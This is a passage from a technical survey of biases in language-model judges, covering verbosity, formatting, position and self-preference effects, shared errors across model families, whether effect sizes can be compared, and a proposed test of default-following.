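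## What model families share and where they differ

A panel of judge models from several families can correct for one judge's defaults only if the others don't share them. Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20 conflict pairs in 100. If their errors are independent, at least two judges are wrong on about 10 of the pairs (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104), so a majority vote roughly halves the error rate. If they share a default and err on the same 20 pairs, the vote is wrong on all 20. Voting can also make the result worse, when two judges with the same default outvote a third that followed the criterion.

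### Length and formatting

The 2026 paper *Judging the Judges* compares the defaults of five judges from four developers. Its bare prompt names no criterion. To test for verbosity bias, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions and then expanded each answer with elaboration but no new facts. In these filler pairs, the two versions average 64 and 178 words, and an unbiased judge should call a tie. The score is

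verbosity score = (share of pairs the longer answer wins) − (share the shorter answer wins).

"Longer" refers to measured length, because 16 of the 50 expansions were shorter than the original. An earlier analysis instead identified the longer answer by its position in the prompt and concluded that every judge prefers concise answers. The paper still repeats that conclusion in a few sentences.

A judge might choose longer answers because they tend to be more complete. The paper therefore adds 25 truncation pairs, each containing an answer of about 485 words and a version cut to about 182. The judge should choose the longer answer in these pairs because it is more complete.

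| Judge | Filler pairs, bare prompt | Filler pairs, rubric and reasoning | Truncation pairs right, bare prompt | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% | +0.68 |

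Claude Sonnet 4 is the only judge that favours concision, apart from a negligible preference in GPT-4o (−0.04). Claude still chose the complete answer in every truncation pair, so it doesn't simply pick the shorter answer. The truncation pairs are less informative about Llama and the Gemini judges, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would get them all right.

Claude's preference is weak, however. Its score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, and the standard error can be as high as 0.14 with that many pairs. The preference also reversed when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Claude may have been following that rubric, which rewards completeness and depth but not brevity, although asking for reasoning without the rubric also moved its score to +0.06.

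One model's results are also weak evidence about its whole family. OpenAI's seven judges in the study by Norman and colleagues varied widely on JudgeBench, so a family average can hide large differences. Claude models are also no longer the only judges that mark down padded answers. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, accuracy fell for all five of their 2026 judges, which come from four developers.

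Four of the five judges prefer formatted text. The last column gives results for the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and in plain prose, averaged over both orders. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges and 53% for GPT-4o. The human figure is rough, since one of the two people was the paper's author and they agreed on only 53% of pairs.

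A vote among these five judges would usually favour markdown. Adding the rubric and reasoning barely helped either. The score went from 0.76 to 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.73 for Claude. This fits Feuer and colleagues' finding that style tracked overall scores almost perfectly for all of their four judges.

### Self-preference under yes-or-no criteria

A panel of judges from different families should more easily cancel out a preference for a family's own answers, because each family would favour different ones. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this preference in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using twelve models from five families. Each model both wrote and judged answers. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program can check the verdict on two of the benchmarks. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas",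 and LiveCodeBench has programming problems in which each criterion is a test that the code must pass.

The measure considers only criteria that an answer fails:

false-pass rate = (failed criteria that the judge marks as met) ÷ (all failed criteria)

self-preference ratio = (false-pass rate on the judge's own answers) ÷ (average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge's general leniency raises both rates, so it largely cancels out of the ratio, but not out of CALM's self-enhancement scores. For family preference, the numerator uses answers from other models in the judge's family instead of the judge's own. Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, whose medical criteria no program can check. They used the majority verdict of five judges, one from each family, as the reference.

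The table gives each judge's ratio for its own answers, with the ratio for its relatives' answers in brackets.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.03) | 1.54 (1.27) | 1.16 (1.22) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 (1.04) | 0.97 (0.94) | 1.03 (1.02) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.03) | 1.03 (1.04) | 1.10 (1.10) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 (1.06) | 1.17 (1.20) | 0.80 (0.78) |
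| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (1.11) | 1.34 (1.20) | 0.71 (0.72) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 (1.07) | 2.21 (1.41) | 0.96 (1.00) |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 (1.04) | 1.08 (1.15) | 1.06 (1.05) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.18) | 0.83 (1.18) | 1.12 (1.06) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 (1.50) | 5.97 (8.95) | 1.00 (1.10) |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (1.16) | 20.15 (11.91) | 1.54 (1.37) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (1.07) | 1.71 (1.70) | 0.90 (0.91) |
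| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (1.10) | 1.78 (1.62) | 0.93 (0.89) |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges have a ratio above 1 for their own answers, but only the ratios for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B are clearly above 1. GPT-5's 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

The ratios are much larger on code, though GPT-5's 20.15 is hard to interpret. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of the code criteria, so it rarely passed other models' faulty code, and dividing by a very small rate produces a large ratio. It may also miss its own errors, because a model that writes faulty code after misunderstanding a problem will probably misunderstand the problem again when it judges that code. JudgeBench's pairs were likewise hardest to judge for whichever model had written them.

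Pombal and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing answers of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands and was zero in the easiest. But they defined difficulty by how often all twelve judges erred, so the comparison doesn't rule out a blind spot specific to GPT-5.

Better evidence of favouritism comes from asking nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. On code, their combined ratio was 1.88 for their own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. This isn't decisive, because the answers a model recognises most easily may also contain its most typical mistakes.

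How much judges favour their own output depends on the task as well as the model family. The Claude judges favoured their own code but not their own medical answers, and the Llama judges rated their own medical answers more harshly than other models'. Judges usually treated output from related models much like their own, and gpt-oss-120B favoured GPT-5's code even more than its own. Using a judge from the same family as the model under test, instead of that model itself, therefore offers little protection against this bias.

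On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points too high out of 100, relative to the reference and to its scoring of other models. Some of that may be real quality that the reference missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also overrated GPT-5, by 1.9 points, and overrated itself by 1.5.

More reasoning didn't reduce the ratio on IFEval. With high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at the default setting to 92%, and its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. The higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more favouritism. If a judge's false-pass rate fell from 20% to 8% on its own answers and from 20% to 5% on others', the ratio would rise from 1 to 1.6 even though the judge wrongly passed fewer of its own answers.

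### What a mixed panel removes

Pombal and colleagues then combined the largest judge from each family in a majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.15 to 4.18, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, where the ratios were already small, none of the five members' ratios fell by a statistically clear amount.

The remaining 4.18 suggests that favouritism doesn't fully explain GPT-5's original ratio. The panel passes faulty code only if at least three of its five judges accept it, and at least two of those three must come from outside OpenAI, so judges from other families evidently missed GPT-5's mistakes too. Among the criteria that every model's answer had failed, the five judges also tended to wrongly pass the same ones. Their chance-corrected agreement on these criteria was 0.31 for IFEval and 0.15 for LiveCodeBench.

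The paper's regression doesn't support its claim that the panel's benefit comes mainly from accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, from a variety of families. The regression predicts the average of the members' individual ratios instead of the ratio after voting, and it associates higher accuracy with more self-preference. The number of families also has a small positive association with self-preference on IFEval but no clear one on LiveCodeBench.

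### Favouritism or better answers

Without a program to check the answers, a judge that prefers its own may simply be right that they are better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to separate the two. Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged all the answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and faithfulness. Three people also scored each answer. The regression is, in simplified form,

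judge's score = a + b × (human score) + s × (1 if the judge wrote the answer) + f × (1 if a relative wrote it) + error.

The constant a accounts for how high each judge tends to score and for differences between the six qualities. The coefficient b measures how closely the judge's scores track human scores, s is self-preference and f is family preference. If a is 0, b is 0.8 and s is 0.25, a judge gives 0.40 to another family's answer that humans scored 0.5, and 0.65 to its own answer with the same human score.

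GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models hardly did and Llama 3 8B marked its own down. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The effects were small, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare them to the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. But most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, so even an effect of that size could change a ranking. The judgments date from November 2024, so the results describe older models.

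If the human scores are noisy, quality can look like favouritism in the regression. Noise lowers b, so some of a strong model's real advantage appears as s. Agreement among the human raters was low on four of the six qualities, though partly because nearly all the scores were high. The researchers reran the analysis with judge scores from other families in place of the human ones and got similar results. This avoids the noise in the human scores, but a preference shared by most judges would also affect the replacement scores.

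*PRIMEAPE* measures family preference by comparing judges with both human annotators and control judges. The controls are needed because most judges might rate GPT-4's style higher than people do. A comparison with people alone would then count GPT-5's high ratings of GPT-4's answers as family preference, even if Gemini and Claude rated them just as highly. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured the related model's answers, by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for GPT-4.

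Belonging to the same model family only partly explains these results. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked GPT-4's down by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. On average, self-preference was 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but 1.7 for safety. Pombal and colleagues similarly found less self-preference on instruction-following criteria than on vaguer ones such as communication.

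### The same errors from different developers

In *PRIMEAPE*, judges from the same family agree with each other barely more than judges from different families, with an average kappa of 0.30 against 0.29. The exception is Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose kappa is 0.64.

The benchmark's five best judges are Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4, each from a different developer. They agree more with one another (kappa 0.46) than with people (0.28). When one of them is wrong, another is wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. Their majority vote scores 48.9 on the benchmark's main accuracy measure, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's own score of 49.4.

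On 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges give the same verdict but the human annotator disagrees. In 57% of those cases, the judges name a winner where the annotator saw a tie. Naming a winner instead of a tie looks like a default that most families share, and it resembles the unsupported winners that Pan and colleagues found when criteria conflicted. But each human label comes from a single annotator, with a later review, so some of these disagreements may be due to mistakes in the labels.

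*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests whether models of different types, as well as models from different developers, make the same errors. It compares three fast LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only probabilities. All five judged the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs, with identical criterion wording, from seven benchmarks with human labels.

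On all seven sets with graded scales, Jev and the LLM judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On six of the seven, they all gave lower scores on average than people did.

To check whether the judges made the same individual errors, the researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each set, 84 in all. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items. Judges that are all strict will often agree anyway, so the researchers estimated an expected rate from how often each LLM judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and label. The expected rate was only 50.3%. For the Decider's confident errors, the observed rate was 86.5% and the expected rate was 47.9%.

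Pooling the judges didn't help. Panels that took the median verdict never clearly beat the most accurate judge in the group.

### When the label contains more than the criterion

These counts treat the human label as the correct application of the criterion. But the judges read rewritten rubrics, while the human raters had each benchmark's original instructions and perhaps their own habits. Some of the judges' errors may therefore occur because their prompts omit conventions that the human raters used.

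ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, is the clearest candidate for a case where the judges followed the rubric and the human raters did not. Human raters gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 36.3% of their scores, while Jev and the LLM judges each did so in at most 4.2%. The rubric describes the top level of grammar as native-like. A judge that takes this literally will almost never award it to a learner, but a rater used to learners' essays might give it to the best ones. If this explains the gap, agreement among the judges would count in their favour, because several of them independently interpreted the rubric the same way.

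Rounding in the labels also exaggerates the gap. When the raters' average fell halfway between two levels, the researchers rounded it up. This happened for 46.8% of the ELLIPSE labels and raised the average across all of them by about 0.23 levels.

Missing conventions may explain some of the judges' errors, but the judges' own defaults could also be responsible. The researchers call the argument exploratory because they inferred the conventions from those errors. If every family had learned in training to avoid giving top marks, the same pattern would appear. The Decider's results also count against the argument. It read the same text, yet in one format it matched 51.0% of the ELLIPSE labels exactly, close to the 51.4% that individual raters achieved against their colleagues. The researchers don't explain whether the text does allow scores like the raters' or the Decider learned their conventions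 elsewhere.

One way to find out would be to give the rubric to untrained people. If they also avoided levels 4 and 5, the problem would be in the rubric's wording, whereas if they scored like the original raters, it would be in the judge models.

Repeating the tests with a stronger, higher-priced judge from each developer (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) changed the results little. On Jev's confident errors, these judges gave the same wrong answer in 94.8% of their verdicts, down from 96.0%. On the Decider's, they did so in 79.8%, down from 86.5%. They still agreed with one another and with the decision models more than with people on all seven sets, and still scored lower than people on the same six. Raising the fast judges' reasoning effort to the high setting didn't help with Jev's errors either, as they repeated 97.2% of them.

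This is a limited test of capability, because the higher-tier Google and DeepSeek models are older than the fast ones they replaced. Still, the paper cites earlier work on more than 350 models, which found that the larger, more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. If that holds for judges, replacing every panel member with a stronger model could make each one more accurate but make voting less effective at correcting the remaining errors.

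## Whether the effect sizes can be compared

The studies use different units, and most of them test different judges, so their results cannot readily be combined into one estimate of how far judge models stray from their criteria. The table lists the main measures.

| Measure | What varies | Unit | Noise floor removed? | Conflict pairs isolated? | Judges | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness rate, Ye and colleagues | An irrelevant cue | Share of verdicts unchanged | No, but reported alongside | No | 6 | 0.566 to 0.977, leaving out fallacy oversight |
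| Excess changes, Lukassen and colleagues | An irrelevant cue | Changed verdicts per 100 | Yes | No | 7 | About 0 to 38 |
| Position bias, Norman and colleagues | Order of the answers | Distance of the first position's share from 0.5 | No | No | 21 | 0.002 to 0.192 |
| Cohen's kappa, Norman and colleagues | Nothing | Agreement beyond chance | No | No | 21 | 0.271 to 0.898 |
| Verbosity correlation, Norman and colleagues | Natural differences in length | Correlation | No | No | 21 | 0.0004 to 0.0103 |
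| Verbosity score, 2026 *Judging the Judges* | Added filler | Longer wins minus shorter wins | No | No | 5 | −0.12 to +0.44 |
| Schematic adherence, Feuer and colleagues | Nothing | Share of variance explained | No | No | 4 | 0.10 to 0.74 |
| Scale-reversal deficit, Kim and colleagues | Direction of the scale | Share of scores | Yes | No | 7 | 0.000 to 0.333 |
| Conflict matching rate, *Multi-Crit* | The criterion | Share of criterion pairs with both verdicts right | No | Partly | 12 of 25 | 8.4% to 65.8% |

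Only two of these measures remove the noise floor, and none isolates conflict pairs fully. *Multi-Crit* comes closest, but it has no default verdicts.

### Why the numbers can't be averaged

A judge that ignores the answers and decides by coin toss has a robustness rate of 0.50 and a kappa of 0. Its position bias, verbosity correlation and scale-reversal deficit are also 0, but 0 is a perfect result on those measures. If every measure is rescaled so that 1 is best, the judge's scores are 0.50, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.70.

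The robustness rate also depends on the number of options. When Ye and colleagues gave judges three or four answers to choose from, most robustness rates for position fell below 0.5. The rate for a judge choosing at random would also fall, from 0.50 with two answers to 0.33 with three and 0.25 with four, so stronger position bias doesn't explain all of the drop.

Even measures of position bias can count different things. In CALM, GPT-4o changed 22.4% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Norman and colleagues give it a position bias of 0.045, but their measure counts only the net imbalance between positions. The 2026 *Judging the Judges* subtracts the second position's wins from the first's, which gives twice Norman and colleagues' figure for the same behaviour if there are no ties. On that scale, the 0.125 they found for Gemini 2.5 Flash would be 0.25. Yet *Judging the Judges*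 found no bias above 0.04 in any judge, including Flash. Its position test used two identical answers, so a judge could call a tie.

The size of an effect also depends on how many of the pairs are close decisions. Suppose a cue reverses half of a judge's close decisions and none of its clear ones. If 40% of the pairs are close, 20 verdicts in 100 change, but if 10% are close, only 5 do. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why they saw more bias on their alignment set, where the answers were closer in quality, than on their fact-related set. That may be right, but they tested different cues on the two sets, so the cues could also explain the difference.

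How a study places the cue can double the measured effect. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labels one answer as human and the other as written by an LLM, then swaps the labels and counts the changed verdicts. If a judge follows the label on 20 pairs in 100 and ignores it on the rest, swapping the labels changes all 20 verdicts. Adding one favourable label to a randomly chosen answer changes only about 10, because half the time the judge already preferred that answer.

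The verdict format also affects whether effect sizes can be compared. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges score each answer separately, twice, and compared the average scores with the same judges' side-by-side choices. The two methods often produced different winners. A deficit based on single scores and a kappa based on paired choices may therefore describe different behaviour, even in the same model.

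Averages are safer when every figure has the same unit, as in the CALM rerun by Lukassen and colleagues. Over their twelve tests, ChatGPT changed an average of 14.0 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median 2026 judge. By this average, the newer judges are slightly worse than GPT-4o, but the result depends on how many tests cover each cue. Counting biases instead gives a ranking that depends on the margin. With a margin of 2 verdicts per 100, the median 2026 judge is biased in 6 tests and GPT-4o in 7. With a margin of 10, the median 2026 judge is biased in 3 and GPT-4o in 2.

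A change of scale can also make a gap look smaller in the same data. The highest schematic adherence (R²) is 0.74 and the lowest is 0.10, a sevenfold difference. Feuer and colleagues later derived a bias measure from it, √(1 − R²), which converts these values to 0.51 and 0.95, less than a twofold difference. They describe this measure as the fraction of variance that comes from outside the rubric, but that fraction is 1 − R², or 0.26 and 0.90.

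### Three results on verbosity

The studies of verbosity bias seem to contradict each other. CALM's robustness rates run from 0.884 to 0.977, which suggests a small to moderate effect. Norman and colleagues report correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges, so close to zero that they recommend no longer treating verbosity bias as a main concern under standard pairwise rubrics. The 2026 *Judging the Judges* finds a strong preference for longer answers in three of its five judges. (Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for shorter ones is weak.)

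All five of those judges are also among the 21:

| Judge | Verbosity score on filler pairs | Verbosity correlation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Some of the gap is to be expected. The two answers in each filler pair have nearly the same content, so length can easily decide the winner. MT-Bench answers differ in quality, so length has less influence there. But if there were no ties, Llama's score would mean that it prefers the longer of two equivalent answers 72% of the time, and that preference should be at least slightly visible in its MT-Bench results.

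One possible explanation is that the analysis cancels out a real preference for length. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and correlated the verdict with the length of A minus the length of B. Suppose A has 200 words, B has 100, and the judge always picks the longer answer. It picks the first answer in the original order and the second after the swap. If the analysis maps the second verdict back to A, both records show a preference for length. If it records the verdict by position but keeps the difference at +100 words, the second record shows the longer answer losing. A judge that always chose the longer answer would then have a correlation of zero over the whole set.

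The paper does not specify, in its main text or appendix, whether the authors mapped the verdicts back, but the size of the correlations gives a hint. If length and verdict were unrelated, chance alone would produce correlations with a standard error of about 1 ÷ √2,391, or 0.020, and a typical size of about 0.016. The 21 published values average only 0.0034, which is too close to zero even for judges whose verdicts don't depend on length.

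Cancellation would produce values this small, because every pair with the same winner in both orders would cancel exactly. Only the pairs whose verdict changes with the order, about 10% of MT-Bench, would remain. The standard error would shrink to √(0.10 ÷ 2,391), or about 0.006, and the typical correlation to about 0.005.

This is still only a possibility. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so the 21 values aren't independent, and the authors may have calculated the correlation differently. They plan to release every verdict with the order of the answers, which would settle the question.

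Norman and colleagues also contrast their correlations with reports from 2023 that length and style explain 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts. A correlation must be squared to be compared with a share of variance. Their largest correlation, 0.0103, explains about 0.01% of the variance, while explaining 20% would require a correlation of 0.45. If the correlations are sound, the fall since 2023 is far larger than the "order of magnitude" the paper describes.

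CALM's figures are compatible with either of the other studies. CALM told its judges to ignore length and padded only the worse answer, so a mild preference for length would rarely have changed the winner. GPT-4o looks nearly neutral in all three studies, but its verbosity score rises to +0.28 when the prompt adds a rubric and asks for reasoning. The evidence doesn't support a single figure for verbosity bias, or the view that the bias has disappeared.

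### Whether the measures rank judges alike

Measures in different units could still agree on which judges are better. Spearman's rank correlation tests this by comparing each judge's rank on two measures:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of judges. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For low position bias and JudgeBench kappa, the squared differences over 21 judges add up to 602.5, which gives 0.61. The other rows apply the same formula to the published figures.

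| Measures compared | Judges | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Low position bias on MT-Bench, kappa on JudgeBench | 21 | 0.61 |
| Low position bias on MT-Bench, kappa on MT-Bench | 21 | 0.15 |
| Kappa on MT-Bench, kappa on JudgeBench | 21 | 0.50 |
| Few verdicts changed by a swap on JudgeBench, kappa on JudgeBench | 17 | 0.89 |
| Test-retest reliability on MT-Bench, kappa on JudgeBench | 17 | −0.12 |
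| Position loss in CALM, sentiment loss in CALM | 6 | −0.49 |
| Verbosity score, verbosity correlation | 5 | −0.70 |

With 21 judges, chance produces a correlation beyond about ±0.43 only one time in twenty. The correlation of 0.61 is therefore probably not due to chance, and judges with little position bias do tend to be more accurate on JudgeBench. Position bias is much less closely related to agreement with people on MT-Bench, the benchmark on which Norman and colleagues measured the bias. The MT-Bench kappas are so close together that small errors can reorder the judges, which may partly explain the weaker relationship.

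The highest correlation, 0.89, partly follows from how the measures are defined. When a verdict changes with the order of the answers, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so frequent changes directly lower accuracy. Repeatability is almost uncorrelated with accuracy.

The two negative correlations could be due to chance. With six judges, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.89 to be statistically significant, and with five it would have to be perfect. The CALM result also depends on ChatGPT, which had the largest position loss and the smallest sentiment loss. Without ChatGPT, the correlation is −0.10.

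Only GPT-4o-mini has results for both schematic adherence and the scale-reversal deficit. It has the highest reported adherence, but also the largest deficit of seven judges on SummEval, BiGGen-Bench and JudgeBench. These results are compatible, because a judge that works from a general impression and writes high numbers for answers it prefers would do well on adherence and badly on reversal. Neither result measures how often GPT-4o-mini applies a criterion it would not have used by default.

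### Separating consistency from agreement with people

A judge's score can differ from a person's because the judge is erratic or because it steadily applies another standard. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, try to separate the two. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it distinguishes a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here, the answer being judged takes the student's place, and each version of the judge's prompt takes the place of an exam question. There are four versions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The model is

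P(score of k or more) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × (θ − β))),

where θ is the answer's quality as the judge sees it, β is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes an even bet, and α is how sharply the scores respond to quality. An answer's θ stays the same across the four versions, while α and β can change. Take α = 2 and, for a score of 4, β = 0.5. An answer with θ = 1 then has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If typos in the prompt raise β to 1, the chance drops to 50%, although the judge's view of the answer's quality is unchanged.

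Before comparing a judge with people, Choi and colleagues check the judge on its own. They measure how widely quality varies among answers with the same score, then calculate the coefficient of variation of this spread across the four prompts, accepting values below 0.10. They also want at least 70% of the variance in the quality estimates to reflect real differences between answers instead of estimation error.

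None of the seven judges passed on every criterion. GPT-4o-mini's coefficient on SummEval was 0.04 for relevance but 0.92 for consistency with the source text. Yet in the scale-reversal test by Kim and colleagues, its deficit on the same benchmark was smallest for consistency. Small edits and a reversed scale therefore expose different weaknesses. The coefficient also includes ordinary noise, because all four prompts differ, whereas the deficit is calculated with that noise subtracted.

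Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are consistently steadier on text, but their figures for Qwen3 only partly support this. The 235B model has a lower coefficient than the 30B model on all four SummEval criteria, but on only three of the ten criteria in the other two text benchmarks. Prompt design also had mixed effects. Adding step-by-step reasoning to a detailed prompt reduced GPT-4o's coefficient for naturalness from 0.10 to 0.01, but raised GPT-4o-mini's coefficients on all five criteria tested.

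Image judging shows most clearly why a judge's consistency should be separated from its agreement with people. Between 80% and 96% of the variance in the quality estimates reflected real differences between images, but the judges' scores had almost no correlation with human ratings. The judges were therefore measuring something other than what people were rating. On text, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5. Model size had no consistent effect on how closely the quality estimates matched those of people.

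One of the comparisons with people is hard to interpret because its result rises when a judge rarely uses extreme scores. It divides the gap in estimated quality between a judge's typical top-scoring and bottom-scoring answers by the same gap for human scores. The ratio is above 1 for nearly every judge and task, which Choi and colleagues interpret as judges perceiving quality differences more broadly than people do. If quality follows a standard bell curve and people give the top and bottom scores to 20% of answers each, the typical answers in those groups lie 1.28 standard deviations above and below the average. If a judge gives each extreme score to only 5% of answers, the distance is 1.96 and the ratio is about 1.5, even if the judge and people rank every answer identically.

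All four prompts state the same criterion, so the method can't detect default-following.

### A common test

A comparable measure of default-following needs the same judges to see the same pairs with the criterion absent, present and reversed:

1. Choose pairs in which a program can check the criterion, such as which answer has fewer words or more examples. Add some pairs with vaguer criteria, such as politeness, on which several people agree.
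2. Ask each judge for a winner without a criterion, three times in each order. Keep the pairs on which the same answer always wins, and report how many were dropped.
3. Ask again with the criterion and then with its opposite, also three times in each order.
4. Count verdicts that change with the order separately.
5. For every wrong verdict, ask the judge which answer has more of the quality in question, to detect misreading.

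Opposites work better with pairs than with single answers, which can violate both criteria at once. If one answer is shorter, "prefer the shorter" and "prefer the longer" must have different winners. One of the two criteria will always agree with the judge's default and the other will always oppose it. Each pair therefore serves as its own control:

default pull = (miss rate when the criterion opposes the default) − (miss rate when it agrees with the default).

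If a judge misses 5% of the agreeing cases and 25% of the opposing ones, its default-following rate is 25% and its default pull is the difference between the two, 20 percentage points. A judge that gets 20% of pairs wrong whatever the criterion has a default pull of zero. A judge that chooses at random would lose nearly all its pairs in step 2.

Some reversed criteria will sound like mistakes. For example, a judge told to prefer the less accurate answer may interpret this as a request for the more accurate one. The prompt should therefore give a plausible reason for the criterion, and results for strange criteria should be kept separate from results for ordinary ones.

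The number of judgments needed is manageable. Three prompts, two orders and three repeats make 18 judgments per pair, or 7,200 for a judge that sees 400 pairs, not counting follow-up questions. Running all 21 judges from the study by Norman and colleagues would take about 151,000 judgments, compared with the 541,000 they collected. With 400 usable pairs and the miss rates above, the standard error of the pull would be about 2.4 points, so two judges would need to differ by roughly 7 points for the gap to be distinguishable from sampling error. Adding judges that differ mainly in size, release date or reasoning would show whether any of these matters.

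Two existing datasets, one from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* and one from Jia and colleagues, pair the same two answers with opposite criteria. Either would become a test of default-following if researchers added repeated default verdicts from each judge on every pair.
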